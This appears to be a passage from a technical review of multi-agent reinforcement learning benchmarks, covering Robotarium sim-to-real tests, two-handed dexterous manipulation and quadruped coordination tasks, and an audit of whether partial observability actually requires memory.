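In Material Transport, each robot drives into one of two zones to pick up a load and takes it to a drop-off area. The nearer zone holds a lot of material, and the farther one holds little. The robots differ in speed and carrying capacity. The material exists only in software. Besides reward, researchers measure how much material remains in the zones at the end.

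The difficulty is dividing up the work. Suppose the near zone holds 60 units, the far zone holds 10, and the team has 70 steps. A fast robot carries 5 units and needs 6 steps for a round trip to the near zone or 16 to the far one. A slow robot carries 15 units and takes twice as long. If the slow robot empties the near zone, it needs four trips and 48 steps, while the fast robot clears the far zone in 32. If they swap, the fast robot needs twelve trips and 72 steps, which exceeds the limit. Both robots might also favor the near zone, where each trip brings reward sooner, and reach the far one too late.

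In MARBLER's version of Material Transport, VDN left an average of 0.1 units behind in simulation and usually finished early. MAPPO left 8.4 units and QMIX 9.4, and both used all the time available. Lee and colleagues also used Material Transport in the four-simulator study, though their scores differ from those of Jain and colleagues.

Jain and colleagues trained PQN, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO on all eight tasks, using five seeds per method, and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. No method performed best on every task. MAPPO's access to the whole team's information during training gave it no consistent advantage over IPPO. In the warehouse task, only robots trained with IPPO made any deliveries.

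MAPPO had been the best method in MARBLER's warehouse, but that result came from the best of five policies after 25 million steps, while the later result is an average over five policies in different software. MAPPO also varied more between seeds than the other methods in Torbati and colleagues' tests, so choosing the best seed would have helped it most. One of these papers could support a claim that a method is "best for multi-robot warehouses" while the other contradicts it.

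### From simulation to real robots

Jain and colleagues ran the best policy for each task and method five times on the robots. In Predator-Prey, where the score is the number of times the team tags the prey, the ranking of the two Q-learning methods reversed. PQN fell from 4.4 tags in simulation to 1.4 on the robots, while QMIX rose from 0.4 to 3.6.

This change is much larger than any in MARBLER's tests. PQN and QMIX both learn the value of actions, but their results moved in opposite directions, which is evidence against the idea that learning action values makes a method suitable for robots.

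PQN's drop is consistent with the lack of action noise in the standard training simulator, which lets a team learn to cut off the prey with precise timing. If a wheel slips or a command arrives late in the arena, the robots may just miss the prey. QMIX's rise is harder to explain, since disturbances usually make a task more difficult. Its robots may have got stuck repeating the same moves in simulation, and small errors in the real arena may have broken the pattern. The prey is also a robot, so the same errors may have made it easier to catch.

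Jain and colleagues tested the effect of noise by adding random disturbances to the actions during training. A separate baseline without noise showed the same reversal as the first test.

| Training | PQN, simulation | PQN, robots | QMIX, simulation | QMIX, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no noise | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Second test, no noise | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Second test, with noise | 6.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

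With noise in training, PQN was ahead both in simulation and on the robots, so choosing a method by its simulation score would have given the right choice. QMIX's scores in simulation and on the robots became almost equal, but partly because its robot score fell from 2.6 to 1.8.

With noise, PQN's gap between simulation and the robots shrank as a proportion but grew in tags. Without noise, PQN lost 1.4 of its 3.0 tags when it moved from simulation to the robots, or 47%. With noise, it lost 2.0 of 6.7, or 30%. For someone who wants a working team, it matters more that PQN's score on the robots nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.7. Noise also raised its simulated score, so the training may have improved the chase in general, not only its ability to cope with slipping wheels.

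Five runs are few for a task in which the number of tags can vary a lot. Jain and colleagues report averages with standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary if they repeated the runs. With only five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about 2 for a large sample. Torbati and colleagues report standard deviations, which look larger because they describe the spread of single episodes. For VDN in Predator Capture Prey, the standard deviation over ten real episodes was 5.5, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.7.

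In both papers, each hardware result comes from a single trained policy, so the error bars for the robots don't include variation between training runs. The reversal in Predator-Prey was therefore observed with only one PQN policy and one QMIX policy. Testing whether it holds for the methods in general would require running several policies per method on the robots, each trained with a different seed.

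### What the robots leave out

The Robotarium's simple robots drive on a flat indoor floor and do not pick anything up. The robots are physically alike, and most differences between teammates are set in software, which gives each robot its own speed, capacity or sensing range. The "drones" in Arctic Transport are wheeled robots with different settings, and its ice and water are regions on a map.

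The policies receive positions that the laboratory's tracking system has measured, so they don't have to interpret camera images. The software hides some of these positions to imitate limited sensing. This makes the Robotarium a good test of whether a team's movements still work despite slipping wheels, delays and collisions. A policy that does well there could still fail on robots that have to find their teammates with their own sensors.

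### Current status and later hardware tests

In 2025, Jain and colleagues presented JaxRobotarium at the Conference on Robot Learning and described the laboratory as open and free to use. That may have changed by late 2026, so it would help to confirm that the laboratory still accepts submissions before planning a hardware test. The simulator is useful even without the laboratory, and the four-simulator study used only the simulator for its Robotarium results.

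The closest later counterpart is a test with model cars at a German laboratory. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies with MAPPO and ran them without further training in three settings: the training simulator, a more detailed simulation of the laboratory (a "digital twin") and the real cars, which are one eighteenth of full size. They tested three policies from three sets of starting positions, running each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs per setting with three cars in each run.

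| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 46.0 m |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 m |
| Real cars | 4.49 | 41.1 m |

At their average speed, the three real cars together covered about 39 metres in an 18-second run, so they had nearly two collisions per run, compared with about one every six or seven runs in the training simulator. The rate varied widely between runs, and a few runs with many collisions raised the average for the real cars. The increase from the training simulator to the digital twin is fairly clear. The further increase to the real cars is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors assuming the runs are independent.

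Lane keeping was worst in the training simulator, whereas a sim-to-real gap would be expected to make it best there. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the control software. The training simulator applies the policy's commands directly, while the digital twin and the real cars pass them through an extra controller that smooths the path. That controller also complicates the comparison of collisions, because the first step in the table, from the training simulator to the digital twin, changes both the control software and the realism of the cars. Only the step from the digital twin to the real cars keeps the control software the same.

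These cars had no equivalent of the Robotarium's filter, so collisions showed how well the policies coordinated, but people had to reset the cars by hand after each crash. Early trials with five cars produced so many collisions that the researchers settled on three. The Robotarium's filter lets it run outside users' code on up to 20 robots unattended, but it also removes most of the evidence about which policies would have caused crashes.

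The cars, like the Robotarium's robots, relied on an overhead camera for their positions. Two studies from September 2026 used robots with their own laser scanners. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) trained robots in simulation to divide the work of collecting finished parts from machines, then transferred the policies to real robots. The robots only had to reach a machine to collect a part, much as in Material Transport, and did not use their arms. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) compared a new method with MAPPO and used an arena with four TurtleBot3 robots, a common research model.

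Both studies come closer than the Robotarium to using robots that sense for themselves, but each used its own robots, arena and tasks, so their scores cannot be compared with each other or with Jain and colleagues' results. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2022) had already tried to solve this problem in *From Multi-agent to Multi-robot* with a shared platform that paired simulated driving tasks with real robots, but outside researchers could not use the robots remotely. Public access is still the Robotarium's main advantage as a benchmark, because other teams can test new methods on the same tasks and the same kind of robot.

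## Robot hands and paired quadrupeds: coordination through physical contact

In most of the four-simulator study's robot-hand and quadruped tasks, agents can succeed only through contact. For example, two hands pull a bottle open, or one four-legged robot holds down a seesaw while another climbs it. What one agent can achieve depends on the force the other applies at that moment. In the study's other two simulators, the Robotarium's filter keeps its robots apart, and a MetaDrive car fails if it touches another.

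### Two hands and 52 action values

Bi-DexHands is a set of 20 tasks for a pair of simulated Shadow Hands, a commercial robot hand the shape and size of a man's. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it for both single-agent and multi-agent learning, and describe it in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*. Each hand has 24 joints, and a policy controls 20 of them directly. In most tasks the policy also moves and turns the base of the hand, as an arm would, which takes six more values. The total is then 26 action values per hand and 52 for the pair. The policy outputs new values 30 times a second, and a low-level controller drives the joints towards them at 1,000 updates a second.

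The state is larger still, with 414 numbers in the bottle task. Each hand accounts for 199 of them: the position, velocity and force of every joint, the motion of the five fingertips and the forces on them, the position and orientation of the base, and the hand's previous action. The last 16 describe the bottle and its cap.

Chen and colleagues matched the tasks to stages of child development, using tests of infants' motor skills and lists of milestones. Pushing a block corresponds to five to six months of age, opening a door to 13 months, opening a bottle to 30 months and catching a thrown object to 48 months. Only some adults can throw two objects between their hands at once. When they trained one policy on all 20 tasks, Chen and colleagues found that it generally did worse on the tasks that children master later.

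"Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning" is too generous in concluding that reinforcement learning has reached the level of a 48-month-old in two-handed manipulation. The policies controlling the simulated hands receive exact positions and speeds for every object, and each policy is trained on only one task. A training run of 100 million steps amounts to about 39 days of continuous practice at that task. The single policy trained on all 20 tasks averaged a reward of 8.9, compared with 32.5 for policies trained on one task each.

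### Opening a bottle

The left hand has to remove the cap while the right hand holds the bottle. At every step, both hands receive the reward

$$r = 0.2 - d_{\text{left}} - d_{\text{right}} + 30\,d_{\text{target}},$$

where $d_{\text{left}}$ is the distance from the left hand to the cap, $d_{\text{right}}$ is the distance from the right hand to the bottle, and $d_{\text{target}}$ is the distance between bottle and cap. The table works through an attempt with made-up distances, assuming that the formula uses metres. It counts $d_{\text{target}}$ from the closed position, since any starting distance would add the same amount to every row.

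| Situation | Left hand to cap | Right hand to bottle | Cap moved | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands approach | 20 cm | 20 cm | 0 cm | −0.20 |
| Both hands grip | 5 cm | 5 cm | 0 cm | 0.10 |
| Cap starts to move | 5 cm | 5 cm | 1 cm | 0.40 |
| Cap comes off | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | 1.60 |
| Left hand pulls the closed bottle out of the right | 5 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm | 0.05 |

The first two distance terms guide the hands into place. After that, nearly all the reward comes from separating the cap from the bottle, and one centimetre of separation adds as much reward as bringing a hand 30 centimetres closer. The last row shows where the hands depend on each other. If the right hand's grip is too weak, the left hand's pull moves the whole bottle and adds no reward. No term in the formula rewards a firm grip, so the right hand has to learn to grip firmly from the effect on the cap.

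The formula also fixes the division of work, because it always assigns the left hand to the cap and the right hand to the bottle. In the Robotarium's Material Transport task, by contrast, dividing the work is the main difficulty.

The task may be easier than its name suggests. The matching milestone for children is twisting things, such as unscrewing a lid, and Lee and colleagues describe a screw-on cap that the hands must twist off. But Chen and colleagues list the cap's joint as prismatic, which means the cap slides in a straight line, so a straight pull is enough to open that bottle. The reward also has no term for turning.

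In the bottle-opening task, a high reward does not always mean that the robot hands opened the bottle. In the four-simulator study, MAPPO and MAGIC earned almost the same average reward, 386 and 383, but MAGIC opened the bottle more than twice as often.

### Throwing and catching two objects

In the hardest of the tasks, each hand starts with an object whose target position is at the other hand. Both hands have to throw at the same time, since a hand that is still holding its own object cannot easily catch another. For each object $i$, let $d_{t_i}$ be its distance from the target and $d_{r_i}$ the angle by which its orientation is off. The reward is

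$$r = e^{-0.2(\alpha d_{t_1} + d_{r_1})} + e^{-0.2(\alpha d_{t_2} + d_{r_2})},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets how much distance counts relative to rotation.

An object in exactly the right place adds 1 to the reward at each step, so the maximum for two objects is 2. An object adds 0.37 if the weighted error in brackets is 5, and 0.14 if it is 10. One object in exactly the right place and another with an error of 10 therefore give 1.14, while two objects with errors of 5 give only 0.74. A team can get more than half of the maximum by getting one throw right and neglecting the other.

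The curve is also shallow far from the target. Reducing the error from 10 to 9 adds 0.03 per step, while reducing it from 1 to 0 adds 0.18. Early in training, when most throws miss badly, the reward barely differs between better and worse misses. Unlike the formula for the bottle task, this one gives no credit for the hands' own movements. None of the four older methods in the four-simulator study succeeded in more than 5% of attempts. Lee and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, a tenth as many as Chen and colleagues, so some of those failures may come from short training.

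### Dividing one body into agents

A pair of hands doesn't divide into agents as naturally as two cars do, so the researcher has to choose a division. Bi-DexHands can treat each finger and palm as a separate agent, for up to twelve agents, and users can combine these as they like. Most experiments, including Chen and colleagues' own and the four-simulator study, use one agent per hand. All agents receive the same reward.

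Each agent observes the whole hand it belongs to, the object and the target. With one agent per hand, each agent in the bottle task receives 215 of the 414 numbers and lacks the 199 that describe the other hand. The agent controlling the left hand therefore cannot observe directly whether the right hand has a firm grip, and has to infer it from how the bottle moves. Splitting a hand further into fingers divides the choice of actions among more agents but hides no more information, because all the fingers of one hand receive the same observation.

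A single controller for both hands could copy any pair of separate policies and would have more information, so in principle its best policy is at least as good as the best pair. Separate agents can have an advantage only during learning, if two smaller problems are easier to solve than one large one.

### Teamwork or high-dimensional control?

Chen and colleagues tested this on all 20 tasks by comparing PPO, which controls both hands with one policy, with MAPPO and HAPPO, which use one agent per hand. HAPPO, which is related to MAPPO, gives each agent its own policy and updates the agents one after another. They ran each method ten times per task, for 100 million steps per run, with 2,048 copies of the task running in parallel. They report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

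PPO did better than both multi-agent methods on most tasks, including some that need two hands. The gap was usually smaller on harder tasks that require cooperation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that multi-agent learning helps there. But PPO was still ahead where the gap was smaller, and the gap may have shrunk because every method struggled on the hardest tasks.

They attribute PPO's lead to its use of all the observations, while each multi-agent policy receives only part of them. The training settings also differed. On most tasks, PPO made 20 passes over each batch of data, updating on part of the batch at a time, while MAPPO and HAPPO made five passes, updating on the whole batch at once. All three had different learning rates. The choice of algorithm also mattered a great deal, since SAC, another single-agent method, failed on almost every task. The comparison shows that one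 controller can do these tasks well, but not how much dividing control among agents reduces performance.

Separating the effects requires a third design, in which each hand has its own policy but also observes the other hand. Comparing this design with a single controller would show the effect of dividing the learning, while comparing it with policies that see only their own hand would show the effect of the missing information. Later work covers all three designs, but no study compares them on Bi-DexHands with everything else equal.

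| Design | What each policy observes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for both hands | Both hands and the object | PPO in Bi-DexHands; SimDuoReal |
| One policy per hand, with a view of the partner | Both hands and the object | DexDuet |
| One policy per hand, without that view | Its own hand and the object | MAPPO and HAPPO in Bi-DexHands; SYMDEX during training |

*Morphologically Symmetric Reinforcement Learning for Ambidextrous Bimanual Manipulation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYMDEX, a method that treats each arm with its hand as an agent and gives each agent its own subtask and reward. Separate rewards give each hand a clear signal when, for example, one holds a bowl steady while the other drops an egg beater. A shared reward would mix the success with the failure. SYMDEX also uses the robot's symmetry, so what the right hand learns about the egg beater also applies,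 mirrored, to the left.

The method clearly outperformed its baselines, including a single policy for all 44 joints, on complex tasks where the hands have different roles. This supports dividing the problem, though the symmetry and the separate rewards may account for much of the gain. For the real robot, the researchers merged the trained policies into one that controls both arms, so the robot did not need separate agents to carry out the task.

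*DexDuet* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps one policy per hand but lets each observe the other hand's state and previous action. The two policies share one network, and the hands they control are mirror images of each other. Chen and colleagues had argued that agents in Bi-DexHands differ too much for simple parameter sharing, which is true of less similar agents such as a thumb and a palm.

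DexDuet's training rule shows how dividing a controller can help even when no information is missing. PPO limits each update by comparing an action's probability under the new and old policies, and it stops reinforcing a good action once the ratio exceeds a limit, often 1.2. Suppose an update raises the probability of the left hand's action by a factor of 1.15 and the right hand's by 1.10. Each is within the limit, but the ratio for the combined action is 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.265, so a single controller would stop learning from that sample for both hands. DexDuet applies the limit to each hand separately. Its training maximises the average, over all samples, of

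$$\min(q_L A_L,\ \bar{q}_L A_L) + \min(q_R A_R,\ \bar{q}_R A_R).$$

Here $q_L$ and $q_R$ are the probability ratios for the left and right hands, $A_L$ and $A_R$ measure how much better each hand's action turned out than expected, and a bar marks a ratio kept between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. On four benchmarks, DexDuet followed demonstrated object movements more closely than earlier methods, with tracking scores 11 to 41 points higher. It also introduced new rewards and a new training schedule, so these gains do not isolate the effect of separate policies.

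The case for a single controller has also become stronger. *SimDuoReal* (Liu, 2026) trained one policy to control two arms with dexterous hands, using a shared reward for moving objects to their goals. Handovers and two-handed coordination emerged without a separate reward for each behaviour. The policy succeeded in 61 of 80 trials on real hardware, across four tasks with objects not used in training.

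More information does not guarantee a better result, though. MAT acts on both hands' observations, yet in the four-simulator study it had the lowest success rate of the four older methods on the door and bottle tasks.

The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a policy for one hand does not carry over to two, because the hands share an object and can collide. The hands depend on each other, but they do not need separate decision-makers, since a robot's two hands can normally share a computer and all their sensor readings. Bi-DexHands is therefore best seen as a test of high-dimensional control, to which the multi-agent version adds the restriction of separate decision-makers. Doing well on that version shows that a method can learn to coordinate despite the restriction, but it is weak evidence that robot hands should be separate agents.

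### Two quadrupeds and a ready-made walking controller

Two walking robots are separate machines, so treating them as separate agents makes more practical sense. *MQE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides six cooperative and six competitive tasks for simulated, dog-sized Unitree Go1 robots. The four-simulator study uses three of the cooperative tasks.

In the gate task, two robots must pass through an opening wide enough for only one. If both go at once, they collide, and if both wait, neither gets through. The robots must therefore act differently in the same situation, which is hard for identical policies unless something distinguishes the robots, such as an identification number or their starting positions.

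In the harder sheep-herding task, the robots drive nine simulated sheep through a gate without touching them. The sheep run from the robots, stay close to the middle of the flock and move partly at random, so the robots cannot just memorize a route.

The seesaw task depends most directly on contact. One robot has to keep the far end of a board raised to the height of a platform while the other climbs. If the robots weigh the same and the board's weight is ignored, the raised end stays up only while the first robot stands at least as far from the pivot as the climber. If the first robot follows too early, the raised end drops. Each robot observes both robots' positions and orientations, 12 numbers in all, but does not directly observe the board's tilt.

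Xiong and colleagues supply a pre-trained walking controller so that a policy can learn these tasks without first learning to walk. The policy chooses a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the controller converts them into targets for the twelve leg joints. All methods use the same controller, so differences in their scores come mainly from how well they coordinate. Bi-DexHands has no equivalent, so when a pair of hands fails to open a bottle, the cause may be poor coordination or just poor finger control.

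Xiong and colleagues trained three multi-agent methods on the six cooperative tasks, with and without the walking controller, using five seeds and 40 million steps. Robots with the controller could learn the gate and seesaw tasks but not the box-pushing and football tasks, which need skills that a walking controller lacks. Robots without it did poorly on all six tasks, and the paper concludes that learning such tasks from scratch is impossible. The test doesn't support a claim that strong, because it left out the rewards that normally help a robot learn to walk.

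Even with the controller, a low score can have causes other than poor coordination. In *CRAFT*, Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025) kept MAPPO as the learning algorithm but used a language model to divide each task into stages and write a reward for each one. A second model, which also processes images, judged the trained robots' behaviour and suggested changes to the reward. The tasks were the gate, the seesaw and one from another simulator, in which two robot arms with simple grippers lift a pot and keep it level. The table gives average success rates for the best three of five runs.

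| Training of MAPPO | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment's own reward | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| CRAFT's final reward, without stages | 15.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| CRAFT's rewards, in stages | 78.3% | 59.3% | 94.7% |

With the environments' own rewards, the robots only partly succeeded: one robot passed the gate, or the arms gripped the pot without lifting it. With staged rewards, the same algorithm solved all three tasks much more often, and each robot still acted on its own observations. A near-zero score for MAPPO on the seesaw is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm cannot produce the coordination required, because it may never have encountered the right behaviour in training. Selecting the best three runs inflates all the figures, but it cannot explain differences this large.

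### Contact physics and real hardware

Both suites run on Isaac Gym, a physics simulator that NVIDIA has since discontinued. It computes how rigid bodies, including jointed objects such as doors and scissors, collide, rub and push against each other. It can represent a slipping grip, a tipping seesaw or a robot that does not move exactly as commanded because another is in its way. Bi-DexHands has no soft or deformable objects, and its water-pouring task uses small balls in place of water. Chen and colleagues also set the friction in the hand's joints to zero, although the real Shadow Hand moves its joints with tendons.

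Sensing is a larger obstacle for the hands. The policies receive the exact position and speed of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from cameras and touch. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave tests on real hands to future work. The hardware results for two-handed manipulation come from other set-ups. SYMDEX ran two of its six tasks on a real robot, after retraining the policy to work without the privileged information available in simulation, and SimDuoReal used its own training environments. These results show that two-handed skills can transfer from simulation to real robots, but they don't show that a policy trained on Bi-DexHands would transfer.

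The quadruped tasks have come closer to working on real robots. Choi and colleagues trained a gate policy in simulation and ran it without further training on a Go1 and a Go2, a newer model. Both robots got through the gate in 13 of 20 runs (65%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%, which includes the simulated average of 78% but not the 92% of the best simulated policy. The robots relied on a motion-capture system for both their own and each other's positions, and the researchers had to rescale the speed commands because the Go1 barely moved at low commanded speeds. The robots only had to walk through a gap in turn, and a good run of this task involves no contact. Choi and colleagues tested the seesaw policy, for the task in which the robots most depend on each other's weight, only in simulation.

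## Partial observability: when hidden information changes the result

Nearly every task in this field hides part of the state from each agent, but that doesn't always make the task harder. A car in MetaDrive never observes the other cars' destinations. This matters when two cars are about to cross paths, but not when they are on opposite sides of the map. A benchmark only tests the history-based reasoning that a Dec-POMDP describes if the hidden information would change what an agent should do.

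### What an agent would gain from knowing more

Suppose a robot has to pick one of two doors, and a light marks the correct one. The table gives the robot's best possible success rate, depending on what its policy can use.

| The light | Current observation only | Observation and memory | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on until the robot chooses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Goes out before the robot chooses | 50% | 100% | 100% |
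| Is visible only to a teammate, who cannot pass it on | 50% | 50% | 100% |

More generally, let $J^*_{\text{react}}$, $J^*_{\text{hist}}$ and $J^*_{\text{full}}$ be the highest returns that a team can reach when its agents use their current observations, their histories or the full state. Then

$$J^*_{\text{react}} \le J^*_{\text{hist}} \le J^*_{\text{full}},$$

because a policy can always ignore extra information. The difference $J^*_{\text{hist}} - J^*_{\text{react}}$ is the value of memory, and $J^*_{\text{full}} - J^*_{\text{hist}}$ is the value of information that never reaches the agents who need it. Both can be zero in a task that is partially observable on paper. Realistic benchmarks have far too many policies for anyone to compute these maximums, so researchers train policies with different amounts of information and compare their scores.

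### StarCraft battles that a team can win by the clock

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each unit in a battle observes only its surroundings. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that this limit hardly mattered on many maps, because a team could win with an open-loop policy, which ignores what happens in the battle. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) points out that these policies acted on the time step alone. A script such as "advance for ten steps, then fire at the second enemy" can work if every battle starts in much the same way.

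SMACv2 makes such scripts less useful by varying the units' starting positions. Its developers also aim for what they call meaningful partial observability, where one agent observes something that another needs to know to act well.

### Kitchens, cards and particles

Overcooked went through a similar redesign. In the original game, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen, and both see everything. Neither memory nor extra information can raise the best possible score, so the game tests only how well the cooks work around each other. OvercookedV2 hides from one cook some information that the other has.

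In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see their teammates' cards but not their own. They give each other clues, and a good player also considers why a teammate chose a particular clue. The two-player version has a maximum score of 25.

The multi-particle environments (MPE) are much simpler tasks in which agents move in a flat space. In Simple Spread, they must cover different landmarks without exchanging messages. In Simple Reference, each of two agents knows the other's goal and can send messages about it. A third task, with a speaker and a listener, mainly tests communication.

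MaBrax, like Bi-DexHands, divides one body among several agents. For example, four agents may each control two joints of a four-legged "ant". Each agent observes its own joints and those next to them, and the team earns reward for moving forward.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues tested whether agents need memory or their teammates' information in these five families of tasks. For the StarCraft battles, they used SMAX, a JAX rewrite with versions of the original and SMACv2 maps. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with a reactive and a recurrent policy, using ten seeds per scenario. They tuned the settings for each scenario and kept the original training budgets, which range from 10 million steps for MPE to 10 billion for Hanabi. Every agent had its own network.

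Their main measure is the memory gap. For two runs with the same scenario, algorithm and seed, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}}),$$

the average return of the recurrent policy minus that of the reactive one. A statistical test then checks whether the differences are reliably positive across runs. Memory counts as helpful if they are (p < 0.05) and if the recurrent policy's actions also depend on its history. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed this test and three others, which the audit bases on statistical links between the agents' observations and actions.

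| Tasks | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate information registers | Agents coordinate at the same step | Agents coordinate over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
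| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%), including all 15 in MPE and SMAX. The other was in MaBrax. Chance cannot explain the difference between MPE and SMAX and the rest, but it could explain the MaBrax result. Even if memory made no difference in any of the 22 scenarios outside MPE and SMAX, testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false positive.

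### What the memory gap can miss

Tessera and colleagues conclude that reactive policies match recurrent ones in over half the scenarios, and so success on these benchmarks rarely requires the reasoning they were built to test. The first claim fairly describes the trained policies. The second is harder to establish, because the memory gap compares what two kinds of network learned with limited training, whereas the value of memory depends on the best possible policies.

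A recurrent policy can imitate any reactive one by ignoring its memory, so with perfect training the gap would never be negative. In practice it often is, and in the MaBrax ant task the median gap was −1,028 points of return. The loss from training a recurrent network is clearest in the original Overcooked, where the cooks observe everything and have nothing to remember. In one of its five kitchens, the recurrent cooks scored 220 points less than the reactive ones. In two others they scored 36 and 40 less, and in the last two there was no difference.

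The gap therefore turns positive only if a recurrent network gains more from its memory than it loses by being harder to train. In OvercookedV2, which does hide information, the median gap was negative in nine of eleven kitchens, usually by less than 30 points. Memory may be useless in those kitchens, or it may help less than the harder training hurts, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

Hanabi raises the same doubt. Recurrent players scored only 0.28 points more than reactive ones, a difference that was not significant, and Tessera and colleagues say that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of recurrent networks in this game. They add that their verdicts describe policies trained with these two algorithms and that a stronger algorithm could change them. The gap may also be small because players in the 2025 experiments observed the entire discard pile at every step, so they did not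 have to remember which cards had gone. A version that showed less of the pile might require more memory.

A positive gap is easier to interpret, because the recurrent policy did better despite being harder to train, but it is still unclear what the policy used its memory for.

### Why memory helped on every StarCraft map

Memory helped on all nine of the original SMAC maps in the audit, which is surprising if a team can win many SMAC maps without observing anything. The likely explanation is that the observation-free policies had access to the timestep. A reactive policy does not, unless its observation includes the time, so it cannot follow a script such as retreating at step 20. A recurrent network can learn such a script because it can count steps.

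The audit did not test this inference from the two findings. Researchers could test it by adding the time step to the reactive policy's observation. If the gap closed, the recurrent policy had been using its memory to track time. If the gap remained, the policy was probably using its memory to track something else, such as enemies that had moved out of view.

The trained agents used their observations even on the original maps. On the map with five marines against six, the current observation accounted for an estimated 68% of the uncertainty about a reactive IPPO agent's action. That is still compatible with a script, because units move and lose health as a battle goes on, so a unit's observation also roughly indicates the time.

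Scripts work less well when starting positions vary, so the gaps on the three SMACv2-style maps are better evidence that agents have to keep track of hidden events. Tessera and colleagues (2025) also report that recurrent policies did much better than reactive ones on the five-unit version.

### Measuring where an agent's information comes from

The other tests in the audit use mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The conditional form $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is the reduction that remains when $Z$ is already known. In the formulas below, $O_t^i$ is agent $i$'s observation at step $t$, $A_t^i$ is its action, $M_t^i$ is its record of the past, $\tau_{t-1}^i$ is its history of observations and actions up to step $t-1$, and $h_t^i$ is that history plus the current observation.

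- Observation–action relevance, $I(O_t^i; A_t^i)$, is how much the current observation reveals about the action.
- History–action relevance, $I(M_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$, is how much the agent's past adds to that.
- Private information flow, $I(h_t^i; A_t^j \mid h_t^j)$, is how much agent $i$'s information reveals about agent $j$'s action beyond what agent $j$'s own information reveals.
- Action–action coupling, $I(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$, is how far two simultaneous actions go together beyond what the two observations explain.
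- Directed action information, $I(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ averaged over the episode, is how much agent $i$'s past reveals about agent $j$'s next action beyond what agent $j$'s own past reveals.

Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty it could have removed, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If an observer who knows an agent's current observation is still 1 bit uncertain about its action, and learning the agent's history reduces this to 0.9 bits, the history–action relevance is 0.1.

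They estimate the measures from recorded episodes, and these estimates can be above zero even when there is no real link. They therefore shuffle the order of each agent's actions within an episode, recompute the measure, and count a property as present only if the real data give a higher value than the average for the shuffled data. They take the highest value across agents and training set-ups, so they call a property absent only if no agent shows it under any set-up.

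In a check on two MPE tasks, adding noise to the observations of reactive IPPO agents reduced returns more in Simple Spread, where observation–action relevance was higher, than in Simple Reference. Two tasks are a small sample, but this result is expected if the measure reflects how much agents rely on their observations.

### Can private information flow be positive?

The main result for private information flow comes from Overcooked. The measure detected teammate information in one of the five original kitchens (20%) and in nine of the eleven in OvercookedV2 (82%). Tessera and colleagues treat the increase as validation of their measure, because OvercookedV2 hides information on purpose.

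But by its definition, private information flow should always be zero for these agents. Agent $j$ draws its action from its own policy $\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$, so once its history $h_j$ is known, agent $i$'s history $h_i$ makes no difference:

$$P(a_j \mid h_j, h_i) = \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j).$$

Whatever agent $j$ has learned from its teammate reached it through its own observations, and the measure has already taken those into account.

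In the door example, suppose only the teammate sees the light, and it steps towards the correct door. The robot observes the step and follows. The robot's success depends entirely on its teammate's private information, yet private information flow is zero, because the robot's own observation already determines its choice. Directed action information reflects this dependence better. It leaves out the robot's current observation, so knowing the teammate's past removes the full bit of uncertainty about which door the robot will choose.

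In practice, the audit replaces full histories with a short window of the past for reactive policies and with the network's memory for recurrent ones. The argument still holds because the measure conditions on everything the policy uses, which is the current observation for a reactive policy and the memory and current observation for a recurrent one.

A positive value must therefore come from the estimation. The audit's results support this, because history–action relevance should also be zero for a reactive policy, which has no access to its past. For the ant task, Tessera and colleagues report 0.46 for reactive IPPO agents and only 0.02 for recurrent ones. Private information flow is also higher for the reactive agents, at 0.50 compared with 0.01.

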